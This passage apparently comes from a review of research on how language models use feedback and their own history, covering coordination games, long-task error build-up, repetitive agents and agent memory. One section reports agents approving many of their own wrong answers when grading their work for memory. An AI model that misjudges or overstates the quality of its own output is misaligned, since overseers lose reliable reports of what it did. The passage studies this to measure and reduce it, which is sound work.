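The prompts listed every earlier choice and its result, whereas people had to rely on memory. This probably explains part of the models' advantage in the first two tests. It also means that a complete record doesn't by itself make models over-react to the latest entry.

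### Groups that don't get better with practice

People learned better than language models in a game where the result depends on what other players do. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in groups of 2 to 17. Without communicating, each player submits a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, players learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much.

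How much a player should correct for an error depends on how many others are also correcting. If the total is 30 too high and each of three players subtracts 30, the next total is 60 too low. Each should subtract about 10, unless the others are not adjusting.

Human groups corrected 77% of the error on average, and model groups corrected 139%. At those rates, a human group that starts 100 too high would be 23 too high after one round and 5 too high after two. A model group would be 39 too low, then 15 too high, then 6 too low. No model ever kept the same number for a whole game, but 19% of people in groups of ten or more did, which makes it easier for the others to steer the total.

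Each session had ten games. People needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game when they were told only the direction of their error, and 0.57 fewer when they were told its size. Most models changed little from game to game. In one condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash needed 0.89 more rounds with each successive game.

Models could play well without improving from game to game. In groups of two or three, with feedback on direction only, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus needed 6.7 rounds on average and people needed 9.3. A group that is fast from the start has less room to improve. The set-up also put the models at a disadvantage. When models reasoned step by step, Maini and colleagues kept only their numbers in the context and removed the reasoning to save space. The models therefore started the second game without any strategy they had worked out in the first, whereas people could remember theirs.

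Practice had mixed effects on problem solving too. *EvaLearn* (2025) gave nine models sequences of seven related problems, with detailed feedback on each earlier answer, and compared their accuracy with how they did on the same problems in isolation. Accuracy rose for five models and fell for four. OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 54.3% to 64.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 55.7% to 46.4%. GPT-4o barely changed. In these models, the ability to solve a problem was therefore quite separate from the ability to use feedback on similar ones. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

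### What room to reason changes

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how newer models weigh a series of outcomes. In each round, players press one of four buttons and see red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time, and the others give red half the time. After 2 to 15 rounds, players have to identify the 90% button.

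In this game, a learner should use different learning rates for good and bad news. A red result multiplies the odds that a button is special by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so one green outweighs two reds.

Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, with little reasoning and with extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, the models' success rate rose by an average of 40 percentage points between the shortest games and the longest, which gave them more evidence. The gain was about 11 points for models that could write a short chain of reasoning and only about 3 points for models that had to answer with a single token.

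Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter, *β*, to measure how a result's influence depends on when it occurred. With a positive *β*, the influence of a result is multiplied by e^(−*β*) with each later round. At *β* = 0.2, a result from five rounds before the latest counts 37% as much as the latest. A negative *β* means early results count most, and 0 means all rounds count equally. Weaker models often had values far from 0, whether positive or negative. Extended reasoning moved the values toward 0 and usually reduced the models' tendency to press the same button again regardless of the results.

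In one game, for example, the evidence shifted from button C to button A around the eleventh round. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's internal state stayed close to its usual pattern for C until the end. With extended reasoning, it left that pattern in round 12 and settled on A in round 14.

These comparisons used the same models with more and less reasoning, so the even weighting comes from the reasoning and not just from better training. The older results may not fully apply today, because Horowitz and Plonsky, Schubert and colleagues, and Hayes and colleagues all asked models to give only their choice in the main experiments.

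Overall, the best models did about as well as the 50 human participants, who succeeded 61% of the time when the best possible rate was 68%. The reasoning models lost more than people did from poor button choices (5.1 points against 1.5) and less from misinterpreting the results (2.9 against 5.8). The best policy is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely to be special, and people followed it more closely than the models did. The models could name that button at the end of the game, but they didn't press it often enough during the game.

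Models still over-react in more realistic tasks. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose batches of candidates to test, seeing the results of each batch before choosing the next. The researchers tracked each model's estimate of the probability that the best candidate had a given feature. A rational learner's estimates should not move in a predictable direction, so if they tend to jump after one batch and fall back later, the jumps were too large. Every model over-reacted in this way on every dataset, and none clung to its initial beliefs. One possible reason is that in a laboratory the model also has to judge how noisy each result is, whereas the buttons have simple, fixed odds.

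### Current models and people in unfamiliar games

The broadest comparison between current models and people is by Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players attempted each game five or ten times. The table gives normalised scores. The gain is a player's average score in the last few attempts minus the average in the first few.

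| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Claude Code is Anthropic's software for running Claude as an agent. The other models in the table used OpenCode, a general-purpose program. Opus 5 gained 21.3 points when it ran in OpenCode.

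The best people reached higher peaks than any model, but this comparison favours them. Each game had 21 to 30 human players, and the first row includes only the player with the highest peak, while the models' scores are averages over three runs. Opus 5.5's average peak was higher than that of the five best people. Whether the best people or the strongest models improved more depends on the measure. The models had larger gains, but the people improved faster as measured by the slope of a straight line fitted to all the attempts (7.3 points per attempt, against 6.6 for Opus 5 in Claude Code).

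The improvement really does come from experience. When Li, Qiu and colleagues gave Opus 5 no record of its earlier attempts, its scores fell by 5.1 points over the series. With a complete record in its context, they rose by 11.4. For Kimi K3, the corresponding changes were +0.3 and +16.9. (Lessons that a model writes for itself from its outcomes are a different kind of record, with risks of their own.)

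The models varied their approach less than people did. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, the similarity between consecutive attempts was 0.66 for the models and 0.54 for the three best people. After a setback, those people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. The second difference is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose these people for their high peak scores. But in the game logs, some models also stopped trying new approaches too early. In a game about making gems, one Opus 5 run concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept repeating the recipes it knew.

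This fault differs from that of the 2024 models, which dropped an option after one bad result. It resembles the weakness in the button game, where the models also drew reasonable conclusions from what they had seen but were less good at deciding what to look at next. But in a game that required careful testing of hidden rules, some people tested less or stopped testing in later attempts, while the models wrote programs to work out the rules.

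Some models also learned which actions had worked without learning the rules that explained why. Li, Qiu and colleagues changed the characters and layouts between attempts but kept the rules the same. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 to 2.2 points per attempt and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 4.5 to 2.3, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In one run, Opus 5 applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Weaker systems sometimes kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

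Improvement is harder to find in professional work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks from 89 occupational roles. Each task has five levels that build on experience from earlier ones. Across 17 combinations of recent models and agent software, feedback and the chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

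## How do a model's own errors build up over one long task?

Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. More generally, if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete without an error with probability *s* is

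*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

A model with 99% accuracy at each step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without error, and at 99.9% accuracy the length rises to 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

The formula assumes a constant error rate. But in one long context, a model's earlier mistakes remain in its input, and Sinha and colleagues found that this makes further mistakes more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. For example, suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every error. The expected number of errors after *t* steps is then 1.01^*t* − 1.

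| Steps | Chance of no errors | Expected errors if independent | Expected errors with self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 13% | 2 | 6.3 |
| 300 | 5% | 3 | 18.8 |

Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because a model has no errors to read until it has made one. It therefore matters only in tasks that the first error doesn't ruin, either because later steps still count, as when a model prices 300 items, or because the agent could recover from its mistake.

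### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy and the model has nothing to plan. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, it receives a word, looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with no written reasoning.

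All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, which implies an average accuracy of about 95% or less per turn. Self-conditioning can't explain a drop in accuracy that comes before the first mistake. The drop may be partly because the first turn is easier than the rest, since the total starts at 0 and the model has nothing to add. When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, the models were nearly perfect at both over many turns. Keeping a running total of numbers supplied directly was harder, and having to look up the numbers as well was harder still.

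To test for self-conditioning, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a longer context alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose.

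Larger models handled the long context better, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy dropped as the number of wrong totals in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at predicting how a text will continue, and a text full of mistakes will probably continue with another mistake.

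The scoring may slightly exaggerate the effect. The published definition counts an answer as correct only if the model adds the right number to the previous total, so a model that notices its last total was wrong and returns to the right one is scored as making an error. Such corrections are probably rare in models that answer with a single number, but a model has more chances to make them when more of the history is wrong.

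Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models learned their thinking mode through reinforcement learning, and in that mode their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have favored correct answers over likely continuations, or that the models may have started fresh each turn because the software deletes their earlier reasoning. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier totals. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring, since a model that ignored a wrong total and added everything up again would not get credit for a correct update.

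The Gemma 3 models, which had no thinking mode, still made more errors after a history with more errors when asked to reason step by step. This happened even when the history included reasoning to match each answer.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many words a model could add up in a single turn. The large models without reasoning failed when given more than six words. GPT-5, the best model in 2025, handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about one error in 9,750 words if errors are independent. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432.

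### Checking old answers or hiding them

To reduce these errors, Sinha and colleagues had models check their last total before continuing. The checks helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but they filled up the models' context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing because they often failed at the check, sometimes by making arithmetic mistakes.

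Hiding old turns with a sliding window, which lets the model see only its most recent turns, worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer as the window got smaller. A window both removes old errors and shortens the context, so this test doesn't show which of the two helped.

A window works unusually well for the running total because the model needs only the last total and the new word. An agent that has to stay within a budget set at the start, or avoid buying the same item twice, needs information that a window would hide.

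### Imitating, copying or losing track

Unlike anchoring, which moves an answer toward a particular number, self-conditioning makes a model less accurate, and its new mistakes need not resemble the old ones. The model may be continuing the text as if it were written by someone who often gets things wrong. Late errors can also arise without imitation, when a model does each step correctly from a wrong starting value or loses track of something because the context has become long.

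In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) separates some of these causes in Qwen3-8B, run without reasoning. At each of 400 steps, the model receives a record containing a short code, two numbers and a random string. It must reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead of processing the record. The model's answers stay in its context, whether right or wrong. Serval scored the count, the processing and the detection of duplicates separately, in 20 runs on each of two computers.

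The model made no counting errors in 16,000 steps, and its processing of each record got at most slightly worse. Its duplicate detection got worse, with the chance of a first error rising from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, but it did not get worse at detecting repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier. It also reported new codes as duplicates more often. On one computer, these errors rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740.

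Imitation is unlikely to be the main cause, because the rate also rose at steps with no earlier errors of any kind in the run. On one computer it rose from 3 errors in 2,682 such steps to 5 in 385, and the figures from the other were similar. These are very few errors, but they suggest that the cause was the length of the context or the growing number of codes to confuse.

Serval tested copying by changing one of the model's counts, at about step 100, to 10 more than the true number. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong count and was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later, which is a previous-answer weight of 1. This is hard to call a bias, since adding one to the last count is the natural way to count. It is also not self-conditioning, because every later step correctly updated a wrong number and would have counted as correct under Sinha and colleagues'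 scoring. When each new message stated the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

The count was also easy to disrupt. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each message led to counting errors in every run, though it hardly affected the processing of the current record. Prompt length alone can't explain these errors, because the block made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, while runs without it reached much longer prompts by step 400 and had no counting errors. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors but disrupted the count in all 20 runs.

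Stating the correct count after the irrelevant text prevented counting errors. None of 20 runs had one over 200 steps, compared with 15 runs without the reminder and 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. It restored the correct count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but the model lost count again in 4 of those 8.

The experiment covers one small model and one simple task. A real agent would also need a trustworthy source for the correct count. Serval didn't vary the share of wrong answers in the history, so the results don't contradict self-conditioning. They show that a long task can also go wrong in other ways, and that rereading old answers won't reveal a wrong count if each answer follows correctly from the one before.

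Copied errors also appear in less artificial work. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes models that predict how a situation will develop. A false fact planted in a predicted state persisted when the model fed each prediction into the next, but faded when the model used a structured reasoning method that didn't feed predictions forward. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that treat an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, as correct and build on the resulting tables and plans. The final answer can then be wrong even though it is consistent with all the earlier work.

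### Estimating reliability when errors cluster

If errors depend on earlier ones, a benchmark that treats every answer as an independent trial may be misleading. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on reading questions in one continuous conversation and programming tasks in another. They analysed the results with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a session passes through states that can't be observed directly, each with its own success rate.

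Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues fitted a model to Claude's results on reading questions, with three conditions in which its success rates were 95%, 66% and 16%. The estimated chance of staying in the same condition from one question to the next was between 94% and 98%, so a bad spell would typically last about 16 questions. They put Claude's reliability at about 89%, with a 95% interval roughly 22 percentage points wide. A model that assumed the results were independent gave a narrower interval. They conclude that this assumption can make reliability estimates overconfident.

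In simulated data with long good and bad spells, the independent model's interval was only 2.4 points wide, compared with 16.2 for the hidden Markov model, and its estimate was further from the truth. The real conversations give much weaker evidence against independence. The three-condition model made Claude's later results only about 1.2 times as probable as the independent model did, and the independent model predicted better for two of the four combinations of model and subject.

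Shuffling Claude's results should remove any dependence on order, but the interval stayed about as wide (22.8 points, compared with 21.8 before). The hidden Markov model also gave a wide interval for simulated results that were independent. Much of the width therefore seems to come from allowing three conditions, whether or not errors cluster.

When errors cluster, assuming they are independent can make a model look more or less reliable than it is, depending on where the error rate comes from and whether the task tolerates mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, testing the model in fresh contexts gives an error rate of 1%, which predicts 3 errors in 300 steps, but the true average is 18.8. Measuring the average error rate over many 100-step sessions gives 1.7%, which predicts an 18% chance of a session with no errors. The true chance is 37%, because the extra errors are concentrated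 in sessions that already contain an error.

### Agents that repeat their own moves

Agents can also get stuck repeating actions. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, call this conversational inertia. They suggest that a model treats its own earlier replies like the worked examples developers often put in a prompt to show it what to do. The model could then copy its own poor moves.

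In one test, researchers placed an agent at the same point in a maze with one of two four-move histories. One history led straight there (left, left, up, up), and the other wandered back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent then had 60 steps to finish. With the wandering history, an agent that could see only its last six turns scored 3.1. Those four moves soon dropped out of view, but by then the agent had made similar moves of its own, which kept the pattern going.

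Wan and colleagues' remedy, clipping, lets the history grow to 12 turns, cuts it back to the latest turn, and then lets it grow again. Clipping raised the score after the bad opening to 32.8. The researchers also compared ways of managing the history in eight environments, including games, online shopping and household tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Full history | Last six turns | Summary of older turns | Clipping |
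|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

Clipping the history did best on average, though only narrowly for the first two models. The amount of history kept after a cut matters a good deal. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.9 when it kept one turn and 62.1 when it kept six. Clipping can also hurt performance, as it did on household tasks, where GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with its full history and 54.5 with clipping. Two of these models date from 2024, and the third ran without reasoning, so the gains may be smaller in current agents.

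Wan and colleagues found that each token of a new reply gives extra attention to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. This is consistent with the model copying the form of its past answers, but they don't claim to have shown that the attention causes the repetition.

They also trained models to reduce the habit. At the same point in a task, they recorded the move a model chose with its full history and the move it chose with only recent turns, then trained it to prefer the move based on recent turns. This training doesn't require knowing which move was better. It raised Qwen3-8B's average with clipping from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

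Telling an agent that it is repeating itself may not stop it. *TIDE* (2026) reports that agents often repeat failed actions despite negative feedback, and that agents that loop more improve less. In 69.8% of tasks in *DeLoop* (2026), Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made. When software blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, the share was 71.3%. Training the model on moments when it had broken out of a loop by itself reduced the share to 13.6%.

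It is less clear whether an agent repeats a move because the move is its own. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes how models tend to reinforce their earlier choices, right or wrong, and proposes a research agent that makes judgments vulnerable to this tendency separately from the record of its own actions. But Xiao and Yu's search agents were no more likely to stay on a bad track when the prompt described the failed steps as their own. If models mainly continue whatever pattern they see, relabelling the history as someone else's will do little, and removing the pattern should work better.

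### What to remove from the history

Carried-over mistakes are fairly common in ordinary conversations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for them in 729 GPT-5.2 replies from real users' conversations, and it flagged 14% of the replies. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and then asked for a different method, but the model kept a setting that belonged only to the first.

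They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. They retested 96 flagged replies this way, and none of the new replies was flagged. This rules out length as the main cause, but the perfect result is partly to be expected, because the replacement also removed the mistakes the model could have carried over. The test doesn't show that the new replies were better overall.

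Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured more directly how a model's earlier replies affect its later performance. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the instructions for a task in pieces over several turns, then replayed each conversation with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 points, but it rose by 22 points on function-calling tasks and fell by 13 on programming tasks, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. Filler of the same length as the original replies had almost the same effect as the single word, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

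On tasks with a simple pass or fail, deleting the model's replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these changes would have happened on any second attempt. But in a small check with 40 conversations that had gone badly, Qwen3-14B did much better with its replies removed than when it answered again with them in place.

Summarising a model's earlier work is a compromise between keeping all of it and deleting it. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with one sentence often gave answers as good as those with the full conversation. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) extends this idea by having a model summarise its work after every stretch of reasoning and continue from the summary, so that its context stays short.

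A summary of an agent's history can preserve a mistake and drop the evidence against it. Wan and colleagues saw signs of this in a test of difficult web research. When they cleared the whole history, 29% of the agents answered before the time limit, and 56% of those answers were right. When they replaced the history with a summary, 64% answered in time, but only 37% of those answers were right. In failed cases, they found summaries that stated uncertain findings as facts. Keeping the last six turns alongside the summary raised the accuracy of answers given in time to 63%.

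## What happens when an agent saves its own judgments and reads them later?

Suppose an agent prices a lamp at £60 on Monday and nobody buys it. The agent writes in its memory file that £60 is too much for a lamp. On Tuesday, it reads the file in a new session and prices a similar lamp at £45. The lamp sells at once, so the agent adds a note that £45 is the right price. If nine earlier lamps had sold for about £60, Monday was probably a quiet day. But the agent will start from the lower price in every later session, and nothing will reveal the mistake because the lamps will keep selling.

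The agent acts, sees the outcome, writes a lesson, and later retrieves it before acting again. Errors that a model rereads during a long task disappear when the context ends, but an error in a saved lesson carries over into the next session.

A new session that loads such a lesson isn't a fresh context, so averaging several sessions reduces random error but not the bias they all take from the lesson. Suppose that without the notes, the model's prices for the lamp average £60, with a standard deviation of about £10. Averaging five independent prices cuts the standard deviation to about £4.50. If every session reads the £45 note and moves 40% of the way toward it, the prices centre on £54 instead, and averaging can't remove that £6 error.

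### A lesson written after bad luck

People often judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time, a tendency called outcome bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models write this bias into their lessons and then act on it. The study ran in October 2026, with an analysis plan published in advance, and used 256 invented settings. In each, an agent had a recurring job, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that cost the same. In a log of the last 180 to 365 runs, one tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

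Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent had used either the better tool or the worse one, and assigned the run a success or a temporary failure. A model read the run and wrote a lesson from it, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A new session of the same model then saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run. Eleven current models gave 90,084 answers.

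The table shows how often they chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one.

| Previous run | Lesson written from a failure | Lesson written from a success | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Succeeded | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A failure might put a model off the better tool even without a lesson. To allow for this, Nakayashiki took the change that the outcome made when the model had the matching lesson and subtracted the change it made with an irrelevant note:

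*(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points*

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. The harm came from the failure and the lesson together, and neither had much effect on the choice by itself. Models that read the same lesson after a success almost always chose the better tool. The small effect of the failure alone differs from the result for older models, whose choices followed the latest outcome within a session.

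The lesson added no observations about the tools beyond those in the log and the reported result. But the models were told only that the memory came from earlier runs, so they may have treated it as additional experience. The study also has no memory item that records the failure without giving advice, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reading about the same failure twice.

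### Was switching ever reasonable?

Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events and that the next run had always started normally. Given that information, choosing the worse tool is plainly a mistake, and the interaction was 4.2 points. In the other half, which contained only the counts, it was 18.1 points. Most of the effect therefore came from logs that left open whether the better tool was still broken.

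That suspicion would have to be strong to justify switching. In one sample setting, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%. Switching makes sense only if the chance that the better tool is still completely out of action exceeds about 28%, but the prompt described both tools as operational. The two halves used different settings, so the gap between them may not be due only to the sentence about independence.

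### Differences between models

Results varied widely around the average. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, with a lesson written under the original instruction or one of two alternatives.

| Model | Original instruction | Note on decision quality | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
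| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |

When given an irrelevant note, Qwen chose the worse tool 4.3% of the time and the other models never did. The six models from Grok down met the study's criteria for carrying chance into the next decision. The effects in GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were small but probably real, although they failed one of the two required statistical tests.

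Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether the affected models wrote worse lessons or read them less critically. The printed examples suggest that both can happen. One of Qwen's lessons was to switch to the other tool if the first failed during a run. In the next session, Qwen applied this to its first choice in a new run, before anything had failed. Grok went further in one of its lessons, describing historical success rates as "a weak tie-break, not a health check".

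Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from chance failures, more than any other model, but never chose it afterwards. In one of these lessons, it wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool. Checking whether a lesson mentions the wrong option is therefore a poor way to find harmful lessons.

### Lucky successes

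Nakayashiki found almost no sign of the opposite mistake, which would be to keep using the worse tool because it happened to work once. After a lucky success, models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the matching lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The interaction was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5, and for every model the results ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to making this mistake, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 settings with the lesson and in none without it.

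This is an upper limit on one kind of effect, and lessons from lucky successes could still do harm elsewhere. The models had a long log showing that the other tool was better, and an agent without such a log has much less reason to doubt a method that has just worked.

The difference between good and bad luck may be because ReasoningBank uses separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model is instructed to consider why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which presupposes an avoidable mistake even when there was only bad luck.

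### Changing the instruction

Nakayashiki tried two ways to write better lessons. The first added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. This lowered the average rate of worse-tool choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%. The second method made two changes at once, so it is unclear which helped.

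Under the registered standard, an alternative counted as reducing harm only if it reliably lowered both the interaction and the gap between the lesson and the irrelevant note. Both alternatives met this standard on average across the models. Among the six affected models, the note on decision quality met it in Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, while the single instruction met it in all but Mistral.

Every failure in the study was harmless noise, so a model lost nothing by ignoring it. In practice, tools sometimes do break, and an instruction that makes it easy to write "no change needed" could also suppress useful lessons, a possibility the experiment did not test.

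### When the agent grades its own work

In Nakayashiki's study, the model had information about whether the run had succeeded. An agent often has no such information and must decide for itself whether an answer is good enough to save as an example. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%, but the answers were not all checked in the same way, so these rates don't reliably rank the models.

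Having a stronger model regrade the memories improved the scores only slightly. For Haiku's memories, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.22 with the original scores, 0.32 with GPT-5.4's scores, and 0.81 with scores from a checker that looked up outside evidence.

Asadolahi and colleagues attribute the difference to shared blind spots, citing a correlation of 0.31 between GPT-5.4's grading errors and Haiku's. Part of that correlation arises because both errors are measured from the same true value. If two graders' verdicts and the truth were three independent coin flips, the graders' errors would correlate at 0.5. The safer conclusion is that the successful checker had new information and GPT-5.4 did not.

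In another experiment, an agent answered 1,534 questions by writing database queries. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar earlier queries, along with the grades it had given them. It approved 76% of its own wrong queries and 90% of its correct ones. About 46 of every 100 queries were wrong, so it approved roughly 35 wrong queries and 49 correct ones. This means about 42% of the saved queries it had approved were wrong.

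Asadolahi and colleagues argue that such errors compound. The agent made more mistakes when more of its retrieved memories were wrong. They observed that 42% of the trusted memories were wrong. An equation that includes feedback from wrong memories predicts 45%, while a version without it predicts 28%.

However, the 28% figure is based on the assumption that an agent with a clean memory would get only 32% of the questions wrong. The same agent without any memory got 47.6% wrong. If its queries had been approved at the same rates, about 43% of the approved ones would have been wrong too, so compounding isn't needed to explain the observed share.

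The self-graded memory raised accuracy slightly, from 52.4% without memory to 54.0%. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when software tested the stored queries and withdrew approval from any that crashed, returned nothing, or filtered on a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong. The tests didn't use the correct answers, so a similar check is possible in ordinary use.

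### Following retrieved examples

An agent can repeat an old mistake because it treats a retrieved case as a worked example. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. One answered questions about medical records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following.

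The resemblance alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Comparing different rules for what to save gives better evidence. The table shows each agent's success rate.

| What the agent saved | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts approved by a model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
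| Attempts that matched the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The three agents each began with 100 to 180 stored examples. Saving every attempt made two of them worse than saving nothing new, even though it gave them far more examples. Saving only correct attempts helped all three. Using a model's approval to decide which attempts to save worked well enough for medical records, but it made the driving agent worse than saving nothing new.

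### When earlier answers take over

Xiong and colleagues studied agents that faced a stream of different tasks. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had an agent answer the same question repeatedly. The question was about a number belonging to an invented company, so the model could not already know the answer. Its memory began with ten records, nine of which gave a false value, and no records were ever deleted. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight randomly chosen records, answered the question and added its answer to the memory.

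In 220 runs with five open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters, the memory ended mostly false in 173, mostly true in 39 and in between in only 8. In two runs, Gemma 3 27B started with eight records, seven of them false. In one, it wrote the true value at the first step and went on to write it 148 times out of 150. In the other, it wrote a false value every time. In a test of larger models, false records took over in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

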